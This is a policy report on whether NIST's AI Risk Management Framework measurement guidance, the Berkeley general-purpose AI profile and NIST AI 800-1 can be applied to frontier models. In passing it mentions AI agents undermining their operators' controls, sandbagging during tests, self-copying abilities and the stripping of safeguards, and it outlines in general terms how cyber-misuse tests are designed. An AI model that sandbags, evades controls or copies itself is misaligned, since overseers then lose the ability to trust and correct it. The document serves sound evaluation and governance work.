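# Whether the NIST AI Risk Management Framework's measurement guidance can be put into practice for frontier models

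## The Measure function and the models it is applied to

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on January 26, 2023. It divides the work of an organization that builds or uses AI into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Measure covers testing, from choosing what to test to tracking results after release. NIST intended the framework for organizations of any size, in any sector, with any kind of AI system. Frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, are among the hardest systems to apply it to.

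NIST writes in the opening summary of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that the framework is "to be operationalized by organizations in varying degrees and capacities". Strictly speaking, an organization has operationalized guidance when it has a procedure that two competent teams would carry out the same way and that an outsider could check. Whether frontier model developers can meet this standard with Measure is disputed, and critics argue that the text leaves most decisions to the developer.

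### NIST and its framework

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. The lawyer Kaitlin Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, calls it "a non-regulatory federal agency". It cannot fine a company for ignoring the AI RMF or keep a model off the market, so any influence its guidance has comes from other people's expectations. NIST's cybersecurity guidance is also voluntary for most organizations, but Betancourt says that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard those that follow it as more secure and more responsible.

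Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST drafted it over 18 months with more than 240 contributing organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to the overview on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* resource page. NIST wrote a new framework because it judged that existing software standards did not cover the ways AI goes wrong. The data behind an AI system may change over time and alter its behavior. The systems' complexity makes failures hard to notice, and the harm often depends on who operates a system and in what social setting. NIST intended a single framework to cover all these problems and describes it as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic".

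The second half of the document, which NIST also publishes separately as the *AI RMF Core* (2023), sets out the functions. Govern covers policies, lines of responsibility, training and attitude to risk across the organization. Most organizations then move to Map, where they work out what a particular system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, and make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. In Measure, they test for the risks identified in Map. In Manage, they use the results to set priorities, respond to incidents and decide whether development or deployment "should proceed" (Manage 1.1). NIST expects organizations to repeat this cycle regularly.

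Each function has categories, and each category has numbered subcategories. Measure has 22 of the 72 subcategories, more than any other function. Almost all the subcategories describe an outcome but give no instructions for reaching it. A typical one is Map 1.5: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST says that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist", and organizations may choose which subcategories to use. NIST refers readers to a companion Playbook, which is also voluntary, for suggestions on how to reach the outcomes.

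### The four categories of Measure

Measure 1 is about choosing methods and metrics. Under Measure 1.1, an organization selects ways to measure the risks it listed under Map, "starting with the most significant AI risks". It should also document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured", so a developer can satisfy Measure 1.1 for a given risk by recording that it has no test. Measure 1.2 adds a regular review of whether the metrics are still suitable and whether existing controls work.

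Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments by in-house experts who were not the system's "front-line developers", by "independent assessors", or by both. A company can therefore meet this outcome entirely with its own staff, so long as they did not build the system. NIST says in its introduction to Measure that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but Measure 1.3 calls for consulting outside experts, users and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

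Measure 2 covers evaluating a system for what NIST calls trustworthy characteristics. It makes up most of the Measure function, with 13 subcategories, and the first four cover how testing is conducted. Measure 2.1 reads, in full: "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Measure 2.2 covers tests with human participants, who should be properly protected and representative of the relevant population. Under Measure 2.3, the organization measures the system's performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Under Measure 2.4, it monitors the system once it is in use.

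The next group covers each characteristic in turn: validity and reliability, safety, security, transparency and accountability, explainability, privacy, and fairness. It also covers environmental impact, which is not on the list of characteristics. Safety has the most demanding wording. Under Measure 2.6, the organization shows before deployment that a system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can "fail safely" when pushed past the limits of its knowledge. Residual risk is the risk that remains unmitigated. Under the last item, Measure 2.13, the organization evaluates whether its metrics and test processes were effective.

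Measure 3 is about tracking risks over time. Measure 3.1 covers "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", and Measure 3.3 calls for channels through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. Measure 3.2 is unusually relevant to frontier models because it covers settings where risks are "difficult to assess using currently available measurement techniques". It calls for organizations to consider ways of tracking these risks anyway, but does not specify any.

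Under Measure 4, the organization collects feedback on whether its measurements work. It ties its methods to the settings where people use the system, asks domain experts and users whether the results make sense, and records whether performance has improved or declined in the field.

NIST's introduction to Measure says that testing should include "associated measures of uncertainty", comparisons with performance benchmarks and formal reporting. But none of the 22 subcategories mentions uncertainty, which is one of the first things a scientist would look for. The introduction also describes the goal as TEVV processes that are "objective, repeatable, or scalable", and the "or" leaves it unclear whether a process must be repeatable.

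### Risk tolerance

Measure 2.6 comes closest to a pass mark, but it depends on the organization's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept in pursuit of its aims. NIST does not prescribe this tolerance, which can be a number or a judgment. Under Govern 1.3, an organization decides how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance", and under Map 1.5 it determines and documents that tolerance. It then compares the system with the tolerance under Measure 2.6 and uses the comparison to make a decision under Manage 1.1.

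The framework sets out every step for applying a risk tolerance but does not say what the tolerance should be. Two developers could get the same result from the same test on the same model and make opposite decisions about release, and both would have followed the framework. This flexibility is reasonable in guidance written for organizations as different as a small retailer and a defense contractor, but it works best when the organization that sets the tolerance bears most of the loss. If a developer's model helped a stranger make a weapon, other people would bear the loss.

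### What is different about frontier models

Three features of frontier models put the guidance under strain.

Frontier models have no single intended use. Measure builds on Map, which starts from a system's purpose. Under Map 1.1, an organization documents the intended purposes, types of users and deployment settings, and under Map 3.3, the "targeted application scope". A hospital that buys software to read X-rays can document all of this. The developer of a general-purpose model sells one product to programmers, students, chemists and banks, so it can describe the range of uses but cannot list them all. NIST calls the framework "use-case agnostic", which means that it suits any use case, but not necessarily a system without a specific one.

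Measure 2.3 presents another form of the same difficulty, because the most informative conditions for testing a dangerous ability may be quite unlike normal deployment. In May 2026 NIST announced, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently give government testers "models that have reduced or removed safeguards". Ordinary customers never get such models, but testers want them because when a model refuses a request, they learn about the safeguard and very little about what the model could do if someone got around it. Tests under deployment conditions and tests with weakened safeguards are both useful, but they measure different things, and the wording of Measure 2.3 fits only the former well.

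Developers also discover many of a frontier model's abilities by testing it after training, because training on a very broad body of data gives them much less control over what the model will do than writing a conventional program would. Under Measure 1.1, however, the organization picks metrics for risks it has already listed. Measure 3.1 covers unanticipated and emergent risks, but it calls for tracking them through "performance in deployed contexts" and similar evidence, and a serious problem can appear before deployment. In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies issued voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, the practices concern AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls.

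Finally, the result of a test depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which is everything they do to bring out a model's best performance. They can rewrite the instructions, give the model a web browser or a place to run code, let it work for longer, or let it try again. Much of this depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory and limits its attempts. Simply allowing more attempts can have a large effect. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. One team could therefore report 10 percent and another 65 percent, and both would be correct.

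A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not find it. Documenting the testing tools, as Measure 2.1 recommends, lets a reader see why two scores differ. However, Measure 2.1 does not set a standard for how much effort is enough when testers look for an ability.

### NIST's AI center and its three names

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory produced the AI RMF. A different, newer unit, which has changed its name twice, does most of the government's testing of frontier models.

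President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. NIST set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the following month. In 2024 NIST added a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations to advise on measurement. The consortium grew from about 200 partners to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Donald Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025.

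On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and to resist what he regarded as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center continued to test frontier models, but developers have no legal duty to act on its findings. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026).

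The third name came with a change in the government's vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". In AI research, superintelligence normally means a hypothetical system that surpasses people at everything. The order's definition, which Business Today quotes in *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, instead covers "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in existing federal law, so a spam filter that counted as AI before the order now counts as SI. Agencies need not revise older documents, as MeriTalk noted in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and the president's science adviser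 had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

By October 12 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its stated role has barely changed. NIST's page for the center describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial SI systems. In May, NIST used the same phrase for CAISI's role in testing commercial AI systems. The center's position within the government is less settled. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. At the time, the center had an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent director.

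### Which version is current

NIST had retitled its general page on AI "Super intelligence" by September 30, 2026, but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" by that name. The framework's own page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, has the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." NIST last added to that page some time after April 7, 2026, and no revised version seems to have appeared by November. Version 1.0, from January 2023, is therefore still the one to work from.

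The revision stems from the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would mainly affect parts of the Core outside Measure, such as Govern 3 on workforce diversity. Within Measure, the most likely candidates are 2.11, on fairness and bias, and 2.12, on environmental impact. The request does not cover test methods, the independence of assessors or the level of acceptable risk. NIST may go further than the White House asked, but its notice gives no date and does not outline other changes. If NIST makes only the requested deletions, Measure 1.1, 1.3, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 will remain much as they were in 2023.

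## What the guidance leaves to the developer to decide

Since 2023, critics have objected to the subcategories that NIST's revision will probably leave unchanged. They say the framework sets no thresholds, lets the developer choose the test, and assumes that the developer knows how people will use the system. All three objections already appeared in an early comparison of the framework with the release of a real model.

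### GPT-4's release set against the framework

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after NIST published the AI RMF. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, compared the company's preparations with NIST's advice in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up ...*.

OpenAI had described those preparations in a system card, a public document about a model's risks and what its developer did about them. The company brought in more than 50 outside experts as red-teamers, people who try to make a system fail or cause harm. OpenAI used human ratings of the model's answers to train away many of the bad outputs they found. It also ran internal numerical tests for a few categories, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm.

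The Federation could match all of this to Map, Measure and Manage, but said it was not claiming that OpenAI had applied the framework. A company's work could evidently match the framework without the company having followed it, and the match was little evidence of the work's quality. The system card recorded several failures, including GPT-4 agreeing to write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested the model for OpenAI, called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

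The Federation of American Scientists concluded that NIST's resources did not provide concrete standards or metrics for judging whether a lab's practices were adequate. For example, NIST recommends that developers "regularly evaluate failure costs" when deciding whether to release a system, but does not say how often or what cost would be too high. The Federation's comparison with lab practice relies on OpenAI's own account of a model from 2023, so it is poor evidence of how developers work now, but the wording it criticized remains in NIST's guidance.

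### No thresholds

NIST's 2023 text includes a stopping rule, set out before the Core. Where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risks. But NIST does not say how a developer would establish that a catastrophic risk is present. Testing is supposed to inform that judgment, and the rule applies only once someone has made it.

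NIST invited comments on its AI work under President Biden's executive order, and some of the replies, in February 2024, asked for more guidance. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) asked NIST to recommend two kinds of limit. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, but wrote in their own names.

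They first recommended that developers decide in advance which test results would require added safeguards before release. Such a limit is a capability threshold, because it concerns what the model can do. They also recommended risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. In their example, a developer would deploy a model only if it raised the chance of a biological weapons attack on US soil by no more than 0.1 percent.

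The researchers wanted both capability thresholds and risk thresholds because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A capability threshold is clear and depends on something the developer controls, but meeting it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They pointed to nuclear power, where operators follow many specific rules and must also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below one in 100,000 per year.

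Nuclear engineers have methods for estimating that number. To apply the 0.1 percent limit, an AI developer would need to know how likely an attack was without the model and how much the model changed that likelihood. The limit is also ambiguous. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent, an increase of 0.1 percent could mean a rise to 1.001 percent or to 1.1 percent, and the second reading permits a hundred times as much added risk. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the link between test results and real-world risk was "still not clear". NIST could have written a risk threshold into its guidance in 2024, but developers would have had no agreed way to show that they met it. Capability thresholds were more practical because developers can observe test results directly. There is a separate dispute over who should set either limit.

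### A free choice of test

Under Measure 1.1, a developer selects "approaches and metrics", and NIST does not require any particular ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, commented on this in February 2024. It wanted NIST to borrow from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

CDT used the example of fairness, which a developer first has to define, perhaps as a system's predictions being equally accurate for different groups. The developer then has to turn that idea into a formula, such as how often each group receives a favorable decision. Each step involves assumptions that may not hold elsewhere, and one number is unlikely to cover everything people mean by fairness. CDT asked for measurements that are valid, meaning closely tied to what the developer wants to know, and reliable, meaning stable over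 time. If they are neither, a fix that improves the score may do nothing about the problem.

NIST warned in the AI RMF that metrics can be "oversimplified" or "gamed" and can "lack critical nuance". CDT said developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many purposes) tended to overlook this warning because they wanted automated tests they could deploy quickly. CDT proposed that developers write down both the concept they are trying to measure and the exact formula they use.

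CDT did not want NIST to impose one set of tests on everyone. Shared tests make it easier to compare models and reproduce results, but they can miss harms that arise only in a particular setting. The narrower objection is that a developer can meet Measure 1.1 without arguing that its chosen test measures the risk it is worried about.

### An assumed context of use

CDT illustrated the third claim with software that screens résumés. Such software may well discriminate against some job applicants but is unlikely to encourage anyone to harm themselves, so its developer knows what to test first. A foundation model could do either, and its developer usually cannot predict how other companies will modify it or how those changes will affect its risks. The Federation of American Scientists had made a similar point about GPT-4, arguing that its context was "far too vast" to establish and understand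 except in very abstract terms.

Missing context about how a model will be used is a serious problem for tests of everyday harms and a smaller one for tests of dangerous abilities. Whether a hiring tool discriminates, for example, depends heavily on how an employer sets it up. A model's ability to find a security flaw in widely used software depends much less on who the paying customers are, though it does depend on what tools the model has.

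CDT did not think a separate framework for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) was the answer. It argued that companies still lacked the basic means of managing any AI risk, and cited a KPMG survey in which only 19 percent of organizations felt they had enough in-house expertise. This is a good argument about ordinary businesses, but it is weaker for the few companies that build frontier models, because they employ many of the world's specialists.

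### Why NIST left these choices open

NIST wrote the AI RMF for every sector, and no single threshold would suit them all. The Federation of American Scientists accepted this point. People can tolerate far more error from software that sorts customer reviews by mood than from software that helps a doctor choose a treatment.

The methods were also immature. NIST's warning about metrics shows that it had limited trust in the existing ones, and Measure 3.2 allows for risks that have no metric. If NIST had named specific tests in January 2023, it would have chosen them before GPT-4 was public. Finally, because the framework is voluntary, an organization that disliked a pass mark could leave out that subcategory. The Federation described the lack of a prescribed risk tolerance as a feature of the design, since developers remain free to do more than the minimum.

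However, other authorities can attach legal consequences to voluntary guidance. Colorado's original AI Act recognized the AI RMF as a basis for an affirmative defense, an argument that can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes. Under a provision like this, a company benefits from being able to say that it followed the framework, but the defense proves less when that claim is easier to make.

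NIST has good reasons for not setting a universal threshold or a compulsory test, but those reasons do not justify exempting developers from explaining their choice of test. CDT's proposal to record the concept and the formula would work as well for a bank's lending software as for a frontier model, without committing anyone to a method that might soon be obsolete.

NIST's main addition since then is its Generative AI Profile, published on July 26, 2024. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* counts twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions in the profile, all mapped to the original four functions. The actions are more specific than the subcategories, but they are still voluntary.

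### A hypothetical case: one model, two tests

In an invented case, two developers, Alder and Birch, hold identical copies of a model. Both have listed the risk that it could be used to attack company networks and consider this their most significant risk. Both have also written down the same risk tolerance under Map 1.5: they will not release a model that can take over an ordinary company network without human help.

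Alder tests the model on 500 exam questions about computer security, without giving it any tools. The model answers 58 percent correctly, while experienced security staff average 70 percent. Alder reasons that a model that knows less than a professional cannot carry out a professional's attack, so it releases the model.

Birch hires two penetration testers, specialists who attack computer systems with the owner's permission. They spend two weeks connecting the model to standard attack software and improving its instructions. The model then takes over three of five practice networks without human help, so Birch holds the model back.

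Both results could be accurate. A model may know less than a specialist overall but know enough about common flaws, especially if it has good tools and can keep trying. Alder used a proxy, a safe or cheap test that stands in for a dangerous ability, and concluded too much from it. Birch also used a proxy, and may have overestimated what the model could do to a real company if no one was defending the practice networks.

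Both developers selected a method for measuring their most significant risk, so both can claim to satisfy Measure 1.1. Other subcategories leave less to the developer, although most still depend on how Alder chooses to apply them.

| Subcategory | Would it expose the difference? |
|---|---|
| Measure 1.1: choose methods | No. Each developer has chosen one. |
| Measure 1.3: use assessors who did not build the system | Perhaps. An assessor might object to the exam, but Alder may use its own staff. |
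| Measure 2.1: document tests and tools | Only to someone who can read both sets of records. |
| Measure 2.3: test in conditions like deployment | Yes, if Alder's customers will connect the model to tools. Less clearly, if Alder sells only a chatbot. |
| Measure 2.6: compare risk with tolerance | No. Each developer compares its own result with the same tolerance. |
| Measure 2.13: evaluate the metrics themselves | It should, but Alder carries out the evaluation. |
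| Measure 3.1: track risks over time | Yes, but possibly only after an attack. |

NIST's Playbook offers more help than the Core here, but it is optional. Under Measure 2.5, it suggests checking construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. To do that, Alder would have to ask whether exam answers show an ability to break into networks. Under Measure 1.1, the Playbook also suggests recording any metrics that the developer considered but did not use. If Alder had considered practice networks and rejected them as too expensive, a later reader would find that out.

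### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have made the fullest outside attempt to fill these gaps. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) goes through the AI RMF one subcategory at a time and adds advice for developers of large general-purpose models. The researchers also pick out the suggestions in NIST's Playbook and Generative AI Profile that they consider most useful for such models.

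They set nine steps as a minimum. Two fall under the framework's Measure function: using red teams to look for dangerous abilities, and tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure. The other seven include setting thresholds, identifying likely misuse and deciding whether to go ahead.

Barrett and colleagues make their longest additions to Measure under Measure 1.1. NIST lets a developer record that it will not measure a risk. Barrett and colleagues add that developers should "not ignore identified risks just because measurement would be difficult". Where quantitative measurement is not feasible, they recommend using qualitative methods such as red-teaming and returning to the risk later. For frontier models, they list what red teams should examine, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and a model's capacity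 to copy itself.

They also advise red-teams to examine an early version of the model, before the developer refines its behavior with further training, and then repeat the work on the final version in case the refinements introduced new problems. If the developer plans to release the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) for anyone to download, testers should find out whether further training can remove its safeguards. Testers should also allow for tools that other companies are likely to connect to the model later.

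The Berkeley guidance quotes advice from the developer Anthropic that experts will need to spend more than 100 hours in total working closely with a model. In the hypothetical case, Birch's two testers would exceed that, with about 160 hours of work. Alder would not meet the Berkeley minimum, because its exam is not red-teaming. That minimum improves on NIST's wording, which both companies could satisfy.

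Under Measure 1.3, Barrett and colleagues want red teams to be independent enough of the model's developers to be relatively unbiased. They recommend paying outsiders who find flaws and giving researchers "safe harbor", which protects them when they test a model in good faith. Under Measure 2.6, they include tests for dangerous abilities in the safety evaluation of any frontier model.

In other places they add little. Under Measure 2.1 (documentation) and Measure 2.4 (monitoring), they mostly select items from the Playbook. Measure 2.6 includes an action from NIST's Generative AI Profile to "regularly evaluate" whether people can get around a system's safety measures, which raises the same question about "regularly" that the Federation of American Scientists asked in 2023. Many of the benchmarks they list will also become obsolete. They tell developers to replace these with similar newer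 ones, which is sensible but leaves the developer to choose the test.

They handle the missing context better. Under Map 1.1, a developer identifies reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses even if the model has no specific purpose. Under Govern 2.1, each organization takes responsibility for the risks it has the information or ability to deal with. The company that trains a model would therefore test for dangerous abilities, while a company that builds a hiring tool on it would test for discrimination. The developer still cannot see what happens downstream, which is the problem CDT raised, but each company at least knows where its own work starts.

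### Berkeley's advice on thresholds

Barrett and colleagues discuss thresholds under Map 1.5, the subcategory on risk tolerance. They recommend policies to prevent any inadequately mitigated risk with a "substantial probability" of severe or catastrophic outcomes. The threshold may be a number, a description or both. They say a developer should consider both what society widely regards as unacceptable and its own appetite for risk.

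In one of their examples, a company commits not to develop or deploy an AI agent that is able to cause physical or psychological harm and has a substantial chance of not doing what people intended, if nobody can currently prevent or detect that failure. For frontier models, they suggest leaving a margin of safety between the threshold and the worst plausible failure, as engineers do in other fields.

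This advice is more demanding than NIST's text because it specifies what a threshold has to cover, but it does not define a "substantial" probability or specify how large the margin should be. Two careful companies could follow it and set quite different limits. Barrett and colleagues explain this by saying that best practice was still at an early stage and that they relied on published work, industry examples, comments from others and, in the end, their own judgment.

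### Trials on real models

In 2023, the Berkeley team tested the first version of its profile by applying it to GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*). The team rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" where it could not find enough information. It published the reasons for every rating in an appendix.

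The exercise was a useful check that outsiders could turn the profile into a set of ratings, but the researchers acknowledged two limits. They used only public information, and they applied the profile after release, whereas a developer would use it while building the model. A poor rating could therefore mean that a company had done little or published little. The people who wrote the profile also did the rating, so a separate team would have to rate the same models and reach similar answers to show that the profile is operational in the strict sense.

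### The latest version

Version 1.1 of the profile, from January 2025, appears to be the latest for general-purpose models. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls it the "first annual update", but there does not seem to have been a second. The team added more resources for red-teaming and a warning about sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. The team also repeated the trial on newer models and published the results separately.

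Version 1.1 uses dated examples of frontier models, which are from August 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It mentions agents but leaves a fuller treatment for later. Berkeley researchers provided one in February 2026, in a separate 67-page profile for agentic AI. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they argue that model-centered guidance cannot adequately address systems that make decisions on their own.

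## Turning a feared misuse into something testable

Alder, the hypothetical developer that feared attacks on company networks, gave its model an exam. Measure 1.1 did not require Alder to show that the exam measured the risk of such attacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) tried to fill this gap with NIST AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, appeared in July 2024, and a much longer second draft with the same title followed in January 2025.

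The guidance is voluntary. It covers deliberate use of a model to harm public safety or national security, for example by developing a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or making sexual images of children. It does not cover accidents.

### Which models it covers

AISI took the term "dual-use foundation model" from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Such a model has broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numerical values) and a wide range of uses. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

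Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI thought developers would struggle to apply this definition. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, they estimated that at least 180 public models met the criteria for size and training method. They thought few, if any, of these models posed serious risks, but they expected some companies to be overcautious. They suggested listing some clear cases. For example, any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might be in scope, and image-only models might be out of scope.

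AISI kept the definition and added neither list. The definition is also somewhat circular, because the guidance on testing is for models that are good at dangerous tasks, and a developer would have to start testing its model to find out whether it is one of them.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) pointed out that some biological AI models, which analyze or generate biological sequences and structures, do not fit the definition. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its comments on the second draft, the center asked AISI to cover the most capable biological models because it considered them the greatest source of risk from new pathogens. The second draft has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse but still does not cover specialized biological models. NIST had asked for information about them separately in October 2024.

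### The seven objectives

The second draft has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of planned deployments.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organization manages misuse risk.

Most of the advice on measurement is under Objectives 1 and 4. Each objective has several practices, each with recommendations and examples of records to keep. A developer may use a different practice and can document why it works at least as well.

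The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) argued that AISI was asking for more than the science could support. It wanted AISI to provide technical guidance where it existed and label other practices "aspirational". It also worried that unrealistic expectations could expose companies to legal risk, which is plausible because Colorado once tied a legal defense to the AI RMF.

In the first draft, AISI called its objectives "aspirational", but not its practices. In the second draft, it called the objectives "target" outcomes and added a footnote saying that some might be hard to achieve fully given the state of the science. SIIA had asked for something more specific than this general warning. AISI uses the same format to tell developers to keep test questions out of the training data, which is ordinary good practice, and to consider how many malicious actors exist, for which nobody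 has a reliable method.

### Describing who might misuse the model

Under Practice 1.2, a developer writes threat profiles before training. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and what harm would follow.

Because developers cannot predict what each attacker will do, the cyber appendix advises them to group attackers by motivation and sophistication. Government hackers differ from criminals who want money, and some criminals build their own tools while others use whatever is available. AISI notes that a criminal organization and a nation state might both use a model to find software vulnerabilities, but in different ways, so each needs its own profile.

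A developer might worry that its next model will help a criminal group find vulnerabilities. The group extorts money from companies and relies mainly on ready-made tools. AISI describes three ways this could increase the harm. The group might carry out more attacks with the same staff (automation), succeed more often (attainment), or be joined by people who previously lacked the skill (accessibility).

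The developer records its attacker profiles, why it thinks they cover enough, and how it plans to update them. A reader of this record could see, for instance, that the developer had left out government hackers, but could not easily tell whether its description of criminals was accurate. In chemistry and biology, AISI expects government agencies to supply much of the information about attackers, and it advises care in sharing detailed scenarios. Outsiders may therefore see only a general description of the profiles behind a biological test.

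### Identifying the ability they would need

"Finding vulnerabilities" is too broad to test. AISI points out that common flaws in websites are much easier to find than flaws in a well-protected operating system, and usually matter less. It recommends collecting examples of real tasks that match the scenario.

How reliable the model must be also depends on the attack. A criminal who can try many inputs on a website with little risk can tolerate a model that is usually wrong, but one attacking a closely watched system may get only one attempt. The developer also has to decide whether the model would work alone or assist a person, and what defenses it would face. For the extortion group, the developer might test whether the model can find common website flaws when it is allowed many attempts and a moderately skilled person checks the results.

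AISI suggests looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently limit what an attacker can do. If the group already knows of more vulnerable companies than it has time to attack, a model that finds more will add little. Finding the bottleneck requires knowledge of criminals, so a developer could be excellent at testing models and still get this wrong.

### Estimating the ability before training

A developer can estimate what its planned model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. AISI calls these "proxy models", which are different from stand-in tests like Alder's exam. Under Practice 1.1, the developer looks at how useful the earlier models are for real tasks, how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards work. It then records which models it used and how it expects the new one to differ.

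The size of that difference is largely a matter of judgment. More data and computing power generally improve a model, but AISI acknowledges that how they affect any particular dangerous ability is uncertain. If a forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger safeguards, AISI recommends testing more often during development and planning additional protections.

One record suggested under Practice 1.3 is a comparison of earlier risk predictions with what the comparison models actually did, where that information is available. This is one of the more useful items in the guidance because it would give a developer, and anyone else who saw the comparison, evidence if the developer had repeatedly underestimated misuse.

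In the first draft, developers listed threats and then estimated the model's abilities. AISI reversed the order in the second draft, so developers base the threat profiles on a forecast of the model's abilities. This saves them from preparing for attacks that the model could not help with, but they may overlook threats from abilities they failed to forecast. As a partial remedy, AISI suggests letting experts explore partly trained versions of the model without a fixed task.

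### Choosing a stand-in for the misuse

Appendix C of the second draft describes five ways in which a test can relate to the misuse a developer fears.

| Relation to the misuse | An example from AISI | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorized attempt to break into a real computer system | A fairly direct estimate of real-world ability |
| Safe substitute | Helping a person make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one | Much the same estimate, if the substitute requires the same skills |
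| One step of the misuse | Fixing a simple flaw in a piece of malicious software | Failure is strong evidence that the model cannot do the whole task well |
| Similar skills | Ordinary use of the model in a biology laboratory | A rough estimate that depends on how similar the skills are |
| Easier task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Failure suggests that the harder misuse is out of reach |

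AISI advises starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. The developer in the extortion example might begin by testing whether the model can find flaws in short pieces of code. If it cannot, it probably cannot find them in full-sized programs. If it can, the developer has learned little about the misuse and should move on to real programs with known flaws, or to an isolated practice network.

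This reasoning works only if the test really is easier than the misuse, which Alder's exam may not have been.

AISI makes a similar point about capture-the-flag competitions, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The puzzles are smaller than real systems and their designers make sure they have a solution, so a score cannot be converted into a real-world success rate. Scores can still help compare models. A new model that scores lower than those already available is unlikely to be much better at finding real vulnerabilities, although AISI recommends asking several independent experts whether the comparison holds.

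Easy tests are less useful in biology, where AISI observed that leading models often matched human experts on them. Tests that closely resemble the feared misuse may themselves be dangerous. AISI therefore discusses harmless substitutes, such as work on a benign virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. However, it says only that organizations "typically find it valuable" to prefer these substitutes when dangerous agents are involved.

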